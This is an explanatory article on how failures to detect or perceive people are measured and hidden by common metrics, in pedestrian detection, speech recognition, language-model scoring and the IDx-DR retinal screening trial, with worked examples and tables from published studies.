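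Suppose a labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. If the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 3,000 divided by 5,000, or 60%, which counts as a match. At 15 pixels, the overlap drops to 45%, and testers record both a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector found the person.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the confidence threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from cars in 31 European cities. The table shows the miss rates of one general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, and two that their makers trained on pedestrians.

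| Confidence threshold | YOLOv12-S | F2DNet | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 11.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.50 | 31.3% | 20.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.75 | 62.0% | 39.5% | 10.8% |

Reading across a row can mislead, because a detector that gives high scores to everything will seem to miss few people. Testers therefore often compare detectors at the same number of false alarms per image. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 per image as a reasonable working condition. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) defines the *log-average miss rate* as the average of the miss rates at nine false-alarm levels between 0.01 and 1 per image.

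*Average precision* combines misses and false alarms in one number. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a person, and recall is the share of people with a matching box, or one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.

Two detectors can miss similar numbers of people and still differ widely in average precision. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) tested seven detectors on video of people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes. YOLOX had the highest average precision, 49.5%, and DINO the lowest, 27.8%, but their recall was almost identical, at 57.4% and 57.5%. Both measures are averaged over nine categories of people and several overlap requirements, so a detector that mistook a wheelchair user for the person pushing the chair would lose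 points, even though a car should brake for either.

Some metrics designed for driving share this weakness. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) starts from a base score that averages accuracy, which falls when the system misses people, and precision, which does not. A system that missed 40 of 100 people and made no other mistakes could have an accuracy of 0.6, a precision of 1 and a base score of 0.8. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) use detailed outlines of the objects in each image to sort detection errors by type, and calculate a filtered miss rate from the sorted errors.

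### People whom nobody labelled

If the labellers and the detector both overlook someone, the test records no error. If only the detector finds that person, the test may record a false alarm.

Labellers also leave people out on purpose. Pedestrian tests commonly count only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible. FACET, a set of 32,000 images that Meta released to test computer vision for bias, has boxes only for people in 52 categories, mostly occupations and pastimes such as nurse or guitarist, so a passer-by who fits no category has no box. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) chose its candidate images by their captions and tags, so no detector influenced the selection, but they excluded images with more than five people in the target categories.

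For Sony's FHIBE dataset, described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and areas. To protect bystanders' privacy, they painted over them with a generative model. This removed the unlabelled people, along with the small, distant figures that are hardest to detect. The people who remain tend to be close to the camera and near the centre of the image.

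A second team could label a random sample of the images without seeing the boxes drawn by the first team or the detector. The number of extra people they found would be the count needed to calculate the bounds for missing data.

### Differences by age, sex and skin tone

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. Two annotators labelled each person's apparent sex and age group, and the one American collection already had skin-tone labels. The study measured the share of each group that the detectors missed.

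| Group | Average of eight detectors | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Women | 21.5% | 4.1% |
| Adults | 23.8% | 5.2% |
| Children | 43.9% | 26.1% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 5.9% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 3.3% |

Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. Faster R-CNN's gap in percentage points was about average, but it missed children five times as often as adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that older software did clearly worse at detecting children. The collections include only 591 labelled children, against 19,524 adults. In night-time images, the detectors missed 63% of children on average, but the percentages are consistent with a group of only 71 children.

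Size is probably part of the reason, since children fill fewer pixels. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. If size were all that mattered, a detector that first finds a 1.75-metre adult at 30 metres would first find a 1.1-metre child at about 19 metres. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers those 11 metres in about one second.

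Women and men had nearly the same miss rate by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

The finding on skin tone has changed. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) reported uniformly poorer detection of pedestrians with darker skin. *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a King's College London press release on the first version of the study by Li and colleagues, reported a gap of just over 7.5%. The later version of the study reports an average gap of 0.44 percentage points in the opposite direction. Three general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, but none of the four specialised detectors showed a significant gap.

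Results on other image collections are equally mixed. On FACET, Gustafson and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN detected 98.4% of people with the lightest skin and 96.5% of those with the darkest, so the miss rate was more than twice as high for the darkest skin (3.5%, compared with 1.6%). With a stricter overlap requirement of 75%, the detection rates were 85.0% and 80.4%. Some of that wider gap comes from inaccurate boxes around people the model did find. Among people with dreadlocks, for example, detection rates for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people were equal at 50% overlap but nine points apart at 75%. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that a newer detector, YOLO11, had a recall of 82% to 83% across demographic groups and did slightly better on darker skin.

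Xiang and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with darker skin on FHIBE but lower accuracy on FACET. They traced Faster R-CNN's errors on FHIBE partly to how much of the body was visible. Among images showing most of the body, skin tone made no significant difference. They also linked one face detector's poorer results for men to baldness, using the same kind of analysis.

On present evidence, skin tone affects the detection of whole bodies much less consistently than it affected the face detectors in kiosks. That is plausible because a body detector can also use clothing and outline. The evidence on children is much firmer, but FHIBE cannot be used to test it because its youngest subjects are 18.

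### Posture, wheelchairs and reflective clothing

Posture and obstruction produced larger gaps than sex or skin tone. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested missed people standing with their legs together, who are often waiting at the kerb, 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or bent. They missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for hiding part of the head. The gaps remained when the test included only the larger figures.

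Nobody can calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users from the main driving datasets, because their labels do not distinguish people with mobility aids from other pedestrians. Liu and colleagues collected a dataset to fill this gap. It has more than 28,000 labelled frames, but they come from three recordings in one car park on one day, with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. Graduate students played the users. Real users differ from them in posture and movement, and have far more varied equipment. The detectors also trained on footage from the same car park, so the results probably overstate their performance.

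Clothing can also prevent a system from detecting a person. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 cars for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each car drove at 25 miles per hour towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The table shows how much two of the cars, using low-beam headlights, slowed before reaching the dummy.

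| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V, unlit road | Honda CR-V, lit crossing | Mazda CX-5, unlit road | Mazda CX-5, lit crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Over 167 trials, the Honda hit the dummy 84% of the time and the Mazda 88%, while the third car, a Subaru Forester, hit it only once (2%). The strips marked the joints and limbs, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate segments instead of a body, but they measured braking, so they cannot say which step failed.

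The Honda had earlier earned the second-best rating in the institute's night-time test, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The dummies in that test always wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage makers to design their systems around those dummies.

Road workers wear their strips on fluorescent fabric, which this study did not test. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) reports tests of four cars from 2024 and 2025 with a dummy in a real high-visibility outfit. By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with the dummy in this outfit. At night, they avoided 60% of collisions when the dummy wore ordinary clothing, up from 0% for the cars that AAA tested in 2019. With the high-visibility outfit, the night-time results ranged from better avoidance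 to complete loss of detection.

### Why one missed frame is not a missed person

A car's camera takes many images a second, so a detector that misses someone in one image may find them in the next. A program called a *tracker* links detections of the same person over time and can predict where they are during a short gap. Tracking also filters out false alarms. At 15 images a second, 0.1 false alarms per image would mean three nonexistent pedestrians every two seconds, so a car can't brake for every detection.

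Misses cluster because successive frames show the same coat in the same light, so a detector that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. Failures also cluster when one person tries repeatedly at a biometric gate. Tracking people across frames therefore removes fewer misses than it would if they were independent, in which case it would eliminate nearly all of them.

Other sensors can help if they fail on different people. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and doesn't need street lighting. *DROW* (2016) describes a detector that used a laser scanner to find wheelchairs and walkers. It often confused the two but located them well, which is what matters for avoiding a collision. However, an extra sensor doesn't guarantee detection. Kidd and Spivey tested three cars, two of which had radar as well as cameras. Two of the three didn't respond to the reflective strips,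 so at least one of those had radar.

Researchers have several ways to score detection over time. *Street Scene* (2019), a benchmark for spotting unusual events in video, counts a track as detected if the software finds it in at least a tenth of its frames, so a person found only after a car had hit them could still count as detected. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) measures the time from when the detector first finds a pedestrian to when the tracker begins to follow them without interruption for one second. This leaves out anyone the detector never finds. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses the movement of pixels between frames to flag likely misses, even without labels. It could run in a moving car, though it would probably struggle with someone the detector had never found.

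### Counting encounters

A count of people needs a different unit, the *encounter*. An encounter starts when a person on a possible collision course becomes visible and ends when the danger has passed. The system fails if it has no stable detection by the last moment at which it could still act:

encounter failure rate = encounters with no stable detection in time / all encounters

Three hypothetical detectors show how this differs from counting frames. Each is tested on 100 people for 60 frames per person, and the car must detect a person by frame 20 to stop in time.

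| | Detector P | Detector Q | Detector R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of misses | everyone, in 6 scattered frames | 10 people, in every frame | 20 people, in the first 30 frames |
| Miss rate over all frames | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| People never detected | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Encounter failure rate | 0% | 10% | 20% |

A tracker can fill the gaps in P's detections, so P fails nobody. R eventually detects everyone and would score perfectly under the rule in *Street Scene*, but it detects 20 people too late.

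The deadline depends on speed. A car travelling at speed *v*, which takes time *t* to confirm a detection and start braking and then slows at a rate *a*, needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

With one second for *t* and 7 metres per second squared for *a*, the stopping distance is 20 metres at 25 miles per hour and 36 metres at 37. At the lower speed, the car could stop in time for the adult first detected at 30 metres but not for the child first detected at 19 metres. At the higher speed, it could not stop in time for either. IIHS already applies a deadline to warnings. According to its *Front crash prevention*, in one test at 37 miles per hour a car earns points for a warning only if it comes at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact, when the car is about 35 metres away.

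A car that detects a person late can still slow down before hitting them, so testers should also publish the distance at which the system first stably detects people in each group. They should report needless braking too, because a car could pass every encounter by braking for anything, including shadows.

The list of encounters must not come from the detector under test. On a test track, staff know when each dummy or volunteer crossed. On public roads, labellers would have to search stored video and lidar recordings for people. Testers also need a rule, fixed in advance, for separately counting people who come into view only after the deadline, for example by stepping out from behind a van.

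There are far fewer encounters than frames, so a failure rate based on encounters is less precise, but it reflects the sample size more accurately. If a system had no failures in 300 encounters with wheelchair users, each a different person, the rule of 3 would put its failure rate for wheelchair users below 1% with 95% confidence.

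## What counts as failure to perceive in speech recognition and language models?

Testers can count requests to a voice assistant much as they count encounters on a road, because the assistant either captures the whole request in time or does not. The software has to detect that someone is addressing it, determine when they have finished, and turn the sound into words. It can fail a speaker at any of these steps, but the usual accuracy figure covers only the last.

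### Getting the device to listen

Most voice assistants start recording when they detect a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". If they miss it, they have nothing to transcribe. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Apple surveyed 61 people in the United States who stutter. Wake words worked "always" or "often" for 48% of them, "sometimes" for 28%, and "rarely" or "never" for 13%. The survey had no comparison group of fluent speakers, so it does not show how much of the failure is due to stuttering.

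A voice activity detector marks which parts of the audio contain speech. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a system built for one person with dysarthria (impaired articulation) and a surgical opening in the windpipe. Marking the speech by hand instead of using the detector cut the character error rate in spontaneous conversation from 63.7% to 50.6%. About a fifth of the errors therefore came from mistakes in detecting speech. Most of those mistakes were triggered by the other person's voice, so the result does not show that detectors often miss dysarthric speakers.

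### Deciding that someone has finished

An *endpointer* decides when the speaker has finished, partly from how long they have been silent. Some people who stutter have blocks, in which their speech stops mid-sentence, often silently. An endpointer can mistake a block for the end of the request.

Lea and colleagues tested an Apple endpointer set to cut off 3% of requests from the general population. On recordings from 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, it cut off 23.8% on average, and more than half for 7 of the 41. It cut people off more often the more they blocked. The researchers then used recordings from 50 other people who stutter to set a higher threshold.

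| Threshold chosen for | Requests cut off | Median wait after the speaker stops | Wait exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| People with a mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| People with a moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| People with a severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The software could perceive nearly all of these requests if it waited longer, but everyone who shares the setting would then get slower replies. An operator who looks only at the overall cut-off rate has little reason to change the setting. Even if people who are cut off 23.8% of the time made up 1% of users, they would raise the average rate only from 3% to 3.2%. Lea and colleagues suggest letting users choose between a few settings.

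Those tests date from 2022, but newer voice agents face the same trade-off. *Everything Counts* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advanced voice mode appeared to rely on pauses to decide when a turn had ended. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) simulated agents on recordings of Turkish conversation, where the typical pause within a turn lasted half a second. An agent that relied on silence alone had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of those pauses. Scoring the words as well shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second.

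*TurnBench* (2026) found a larger benefit from language cues. Detectors that relied on silence, including an OpenAI setting, were more likely to end a person's turn too early than detectors that also used the person's words. Using the words probably helps less when the software cannot make them out, as with severe dysarthria.

Holding a button while speaking avoids both the wake word and the endpointer. All 27 survey respondents whose device let them do this found it useful. But dysarthria often comes from conditions such as cerebral palsy that also affect the hands, and some people with these conditions rely on voice control because they cannot easily press a button.

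### Why word error rate hides lost speech

Testers usually score transcription by word error rate (WER), which compares the software's text with a reference transcript made by a person:

WER = (S + I + D)/N

S counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), I counts insertions (extra words), D counts deletions (missing words), and N is the number of words in the reference. If someone says "please call my sister at noon today" and the software writes "please please call my sister at new", there is one insertion, one substitution and one deletion, so the WER is 3/7, or 43%.

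The formula counts a lost sentence as a few missing words. In this invented example, four assistants each receive ten six-word commands.

| Assistant | What goes wrong | WER | Commands lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mishears one minor word in each of six commands | 10% | 0 |
| B | Cuts off two commands halfway | 10% | 2 |
| C | Returns no text for one command | 10% | 1 |
| D | Does not wake for four commands | 0% | 4 |

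Assistant D has the best score because its WER covers only the six commands it recorded. B's deletions would show the problem if the tester reported them separately, along with the number of commands that lost their ending.

When the steps are tested separately, the WER can also leave out lost speech. Lea and colleagues found that 80.9% of the transcription errors in the same 41 people's speech were insertions, mostly linked to repeated sounds and words, and only 1.6% were deletions. The recogniser probably received complete recordings, since there would likely be more deletions if the endpointer had first cut off a quarter of the requests. Adjusting the recogniser and removing repetitions from its text lowered the WER from 25.4% to 9.9%. Improving the endpointer is a separate gain, and a user needs both.

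Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, ran six commercial services on interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group, and counted the recordings for which each service returned no text. There were 113 for Google's Chirp model, 75 for AssemblyAI, 38 for Microsoft, 29 for Rev AI, 12 for OpenAI's Whisper and 9 for Amazon. A second run gave the same result. The empty results made up under 2% of the recordings for every service, and Mei and colleagues scored each one as a word error rate of 100%.

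More of the failed recordings came from people with aphasia, but so did about 70% of all recordings in the final sample. That would produce the imbalance even if the services failed equally often in both groups.

Default settings caused much larger losses. Microsoft's default mode stopped transcribing at long pauses, and its word error rate was 79%. In a mode that keeps listening, the rate was 17% for speakers with aphasia and 9% for the control group. A customer who kept the default would have lost most of what some speakers said. The transcripts date from October 2023, so they do not describe the current services.

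Word error rate (WER) also depends on how it is averaged. Mei and colleagues pooled all the words in each group, which gives long recordings more weight. Control speakers averaged 100 words per recording and people with aphasia 27, so an empty transcript of a short answer barely affects the pooled rate. Averaging the WERs of individual recordings instead raised the result by 4 to 9 percentage points.

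### Whose speech the tests include

A group's average error rate can hide people whose speech a recogniser transcribes very poorly. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on eight speakers. The leading services had a word error rate of about 1–2% for mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51% for severe dysarthria. The mild group had only two speakers and the severe group four, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to sampling chance.

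*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 25 recent systems on 11,218 recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The best system had a word error rate (WER) of 13.4%, and errors rose sharply with the severity of the dysarthria. Further training on dysarthric speech from other people cut one model's WER from 13.9% to 6.7%, so a lack of suitable training data caused much of the difficulty.

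A transcript with half its words wrong formally counts as an ordinary error because the software produced text, but it may be no more usable than an empty one for someone trying to control a wheelchair or write a message. One way to measure these failures is to count the people whose word error rate (WER) is too high for the purpose. Lea and colleagues used 10% as a possible limit for voice assistants. Of their 41 speakers, 49% were below it before the changes to the recogniser and 66% afterwards. The limit should depend on the task. Before the changes, Apple's assistant would have chosen the wrong action for about 10% of these speakers' requests, far less than their WER suggests.

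The evidence is thinner for other groups. Lea and colleagues say that their changes do not address the altered vowels and resonance in some deaf people's speech. Mei and colleagues found in their audit that the word error rate was about 5 points higher for African American speakers than for White speakers after accounting for aphasia, pauses, noise and education. But the collection does not systematically record dialect, so the gap could have causes other than dialect.

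Studies can exclude some speech, including children's, before testing begins. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a study of software for people who stutter, excluded 128 of 245 recordings because they were conversations between a child and an adult with short or fragmented utterances. Mei and colleagues removed recordings that contained an unintelligible word, because such a word might stop a service from understanding the rest. These exclusions leave out some of the speech that is hardest to recognise.

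### Text that nobody spoke

Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text in 1.7% of its transcripts of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of its transcripts of control speakers. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false claim of authority. In one case, a speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller".

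Pauses explain part of the difference between the groups. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia had no detectable voice, against 15% for a control speaker. In the regression, a difference of that size multiplies the odds of invented text by about 1.3. Aphasia itself multiplies them by about 1.4, although that estimate is imprecise. A voice activity detector measured the pauses, so some of them may have been faint speech that the detector missed.

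The 1.4% overall rate is probably too low. The researchers looked for recordings that Whisper transcribed differently on two runs, so they would have missed any invented text that it repeated word for word. When they retested the 187 affected recordings in December 2023, after an update, only 12 still produced invented text, 9 of them from speakers with aphasia. Services from five other companies invented nothing on the same recordings. That comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had selected the recordings for Whisper's failures. Mei and colleagues later found that the five services invented nothing in their own sample either, which makes the result more credible.

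WER is a poor measure of invented text because it depends on how much the person said. Twenty invented words after a four-word sentence give a WER of 500%, but after a 200-word answer they add only 10 points. Moure and colleagues cap each recording's WER at 100% to avoid extreme values, but this gives an empty transcript the same score as a page of invented text. If nobody spoke, WER is undefined because it divides by the number of words spoken, so researchers instead report how often a recogniser writes anything when there is no speech.

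The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on which sounds researchers choose. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% on another set. Newer recognisers also hallucinate. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of noise recordings, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%. Zolkepli notes that developers trained later models on Whisper's transcripts, so those models may have inherited its defects.

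Developers can reduce invented text. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the signals inside Whisper and cut the 86.9% rate to 27.3%, with only a small increase in WER on real speech. The model in *Whisper-Aware LLM* wrote text for 4.5% of the noise recordings. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports no harmful invented text on the recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had found it, although the model got stuck repeating itself on ten. Its developers remove any word that appears to last less than 50 milliseconds. Such filters could delete real speech that is faint or broken, so testers should check whether deletions rise when a developer adds one, especially for people with speech impairments.

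### Inability and refusal in language models

Language models that accept text, images and sound can fail to give a usable answer for reasons that look similar in a results file.

| What happened | Is it a failure to perceive? |
|---|---|
| The photograph or recording never reached the model, or the file was unreadable | Yes, if a person was in it |
| The model cannot handle the person's language or script | Yes, if it extracts nothing usable |
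| The output was empty, endless or in the wrong form | Unclear without a further test |
| The answer was usable but the scoring program could not read it | No, the test failed |
| The developer's policy forbids an answer | Usually not, because the model may have processed the input |

If a blind user asks a model to describe a face in a photograph, a policy refusal and a failure to find the face both leave the user without a description, so both belong in an end-to-end failure rate. But the developer would fix a refusal by changing a rule and a missed face by improving the model. A tester can often distinguish them by asking a permitted question about the same person, such as the colour of their jacket. A correct answer means that the model perceived the person, at least in part.

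Changing the instructions is another useful test. In tests by Moure and colleagues, Audio Flamingo 3 had a WER of 49.5% because it often described or commented on the recording instead of transcribing it. A structured prompt lowered its WER to about 16%, so it could already recognise most of the words. In tests by Alsayegh and Masood, GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language when transcribing severely dysarthric speech. An instruction to transcribe word for word lowered its WER only from 60.1% to 52.9%, which suggests that most of the remaining errors came from failing to recognise the speech.

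Scoring programs can also create failures, because many look for an answer in a fixed format. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that one such program could not read 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's answers on a multiple-choice science test, but could read all of a larger version's answers. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) examined unreadable answers and found that many from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were refusals to pass moral judgement on so little information. Counting all unreadable answers as "parsing errors" would have mixed these refusals with formatting mistakes.

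### How scoring changes the result

Evaluators can drop missing answers, mark them wrong or list them separately. Suppose model M answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 150 wrongly, refuses 100, and gives unreadable output for 50. Model N answers 760 correctly and 240 wrongly.

| Treatment of missing answers | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Drop all of them | 82.4% | 76% |
| Drop refusals, mark unreadable output wrong | 77.8% | 76% |
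| Mark all of them wrong | 70% | 76% |

The scoring rule alone can determine which model appears better. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unreadable responses from its accuracy scores, although it describes them as genuine problems with the models. They made up 1.3% of a checked sample, so excluding them had little effect on the average. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also excludes them but reports the share of valid answers for each model (98.49% overall), so readers can see how many are missing.

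*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong, so that a model cannot raise its score by skipping hard questions. This is the better default for a test of how often people get the right answer, but it also rewards guessing. In a test without the images that questions referred to, some GPT-5 models occasionally replied that the figure was missing. Those replies were accurate but scored zero, while a model that guessed among five options would have been right about a fifth of the time. In earlier tests, many models answered confidently when images were missing or blank, and this scoring rule would favour them.

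*RefusalBench* (2025) avoids the conflict by scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately. It measures how often a model answers the answerable ones correctly, how often it refuses the unanswerable ones for the right reason, and how often it refuses overall.

This method requires a reliable way to recognise a refusal. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that annotators could disagree about whether a reply was a refusal when it pointed out that the request was illegal and suggested a lawful alternative. Two models also refused at different rates, 44% and 23% on one set of prompts, so leaving out refusals would have meant comparing them on different questions.

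Missing answers can also bias a comparison between groups. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested models that grade other models' work. In one task, one model declined to grade a quarter of the items and another declined none. The missing grades were not a random sample, and rewording a prompt could change whether a model answered. A model that declined more often for people who write in one dialect could still look equally accurate for every group. *JudgeSense* gives the best and worst cases for the missing grades, and testers can calculate the same kind of bounds for faces a detector missed.

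### When abstaining widens the gap

Developers sometimes design a model to decline cases when its confidence is low and send them to a person. This resembles a biometric quality check. The share of cases the model answers is its *coverage*.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but the groups with the lowest accuracy gained little or became less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained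 more.

A confidence threshold can miss errors because a model can be confident and wrong. In the X-ray test, the model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It may then classify an untreated patient as healthy with high confidence, and the threshold will not send that patient to a doctor.

Jones and colleagues analysed the *margin*, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. The model abstains when the margin is close to zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, abstaining raises the group's accuracy if it started above 50% and lowers it if it started below 50%. The following figures apply the same threshold to three invented groups whose bell curves have equal width.

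| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model answers everyone | 84% | 60% | 40% |
| Share answered with the threshold | 52% | 33% | 33% |
| Accuracy among those answered | 96% | 68% | 32% |
| Correct answers as a share of everyone | 50% | 23% | 11% |

Group C gets fewer answers than group A, and those answers are less reliable than before. Sending the two thirds of group C who get no answer to a competent person would still help them, so the outcome depends on the fallback as well as the model. The 22% of group C who get a confident wrong answer would not reach that person.

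Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they trained models to reach similar accuracy for every group before any abstention, a confidence threshold improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires a group label for each example, which developers often lack.

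## How do medical studies report tests that give no result?

Medical researchers were already writing in the 1980s about diagnostic tests that give no answer. The usual measures of a test's accuracy cover only positive and negative results. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom the test correctly flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Researchers calculate both from a table with rows for positive and negative results and columns for people with and without the disease, as determined by a *reference standard*, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. The table has no row for a patient whose test is neither positive nor negative.

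Software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, often gives patients no result. A nurse or assistant photographs the back of each eye, and the software checks the quality of the photographs before looking for disease. If blur, poor light or a cataract (a clouded lens) hides the retina, the software labels the image ungradable and gives no diagnosis.

### The IDx-DR trial

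In 2018, US regulators authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the manufacturer-funded trial behind that decision. In 2017, staff at ten primary care practices, who had received four hours of training, photographed the eyes of people with diabetes. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same people. Specialists graded these images without seeing the software's results, and their grades served as the reference standard.

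The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people. Eight did not finish, 40 had no completed reference grading, and the software gave no diagnosis for 33. Among the remaining 819, the software flagged 173 of the 198 people with disease that needed referral, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. The paper's headline sensitivity and specificity, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model.

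The main analysis by Abràmoff and colleagues includes only people with both a diagnosis from the software and a reference grading, although they call the design "intent-to-screen", which suggests that everyone is counted. Of the people with a reference grading, 33 (3.9%) had no diagnosis from the software, and ten of those 33 had the disease. If those ten are counted as missed, sensitivity falls to 83.2% (173 of 208).

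The paper gives a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40 people without a reference grading, which lowers sensitivity to 80.7%. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, and even in this case it did. But the calculation leaves out the ten ungradable patients with disease. The 80.7% figure implies about 16 additional missed patients, and adding the ten brings sensitivity to roughly 77%. The 95% interval then reaches down to about 71%, so the trial would have failed. The software is very unlikely to have been wrong about all 40 people, so this is a reason to publish the combined figure rather than to doubt the approval.

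The 3.9% also depended on giving operators up to six tries, three with the patient's pupils in their natural state and three more after eye drops to widen them. The first try worked for only 64.7% of participants, and 23.6% needed the drops. A clinic that could not use drops would have had no result for roughly a quarter of its patients.

### Who was left out

The paper compares the 73 people missing from the analysis with the 819 included. The same counts give the share of each group that dropped out.

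| Group | People | Missing from the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 604 | 6.3% |
| 65 and over | 288 | 12.2% |
| White | 557 | 6.1% |
| Black | 265 | 12.8% |
| Clear or artificial lens | 772 | 4.9% |
| Clouded lens, or lens that graders could not assess | 120 | 29.2% |

Abràmoff and colleagues found a significant difference only for the lens, and none for race or average age. But comparing Black with White participants directly, or one age band with the other, gives gaps that chance would produce less than once in 200 tests. The table does not show that the software rejected more Black or older people, because 40 of the 73 excluded participants were left out for lack of a reference grading. Cataracts, which become more common with age, probably explain part of the age gap.

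Human readers also differ in what they count as ungradable. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019), individual readers in an urban screening programme called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable.

The ungradable rate also depends on the camera, and manufacturers have been changing it. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a successor to IDx-DR that uses a cheaper handheld camera. It takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina, while the quality check is essentially the same. With fewer pictures, the check has fewer chances to fail someone, but lower contrast could make each picture more likely to fail, so the 3.9% from 2017 is a poor guide to the newer device's rate. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care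 screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of a rival product, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. A clinic choosing between such products needs the ungradable rate for each camera, broken down by age, race and cataract.

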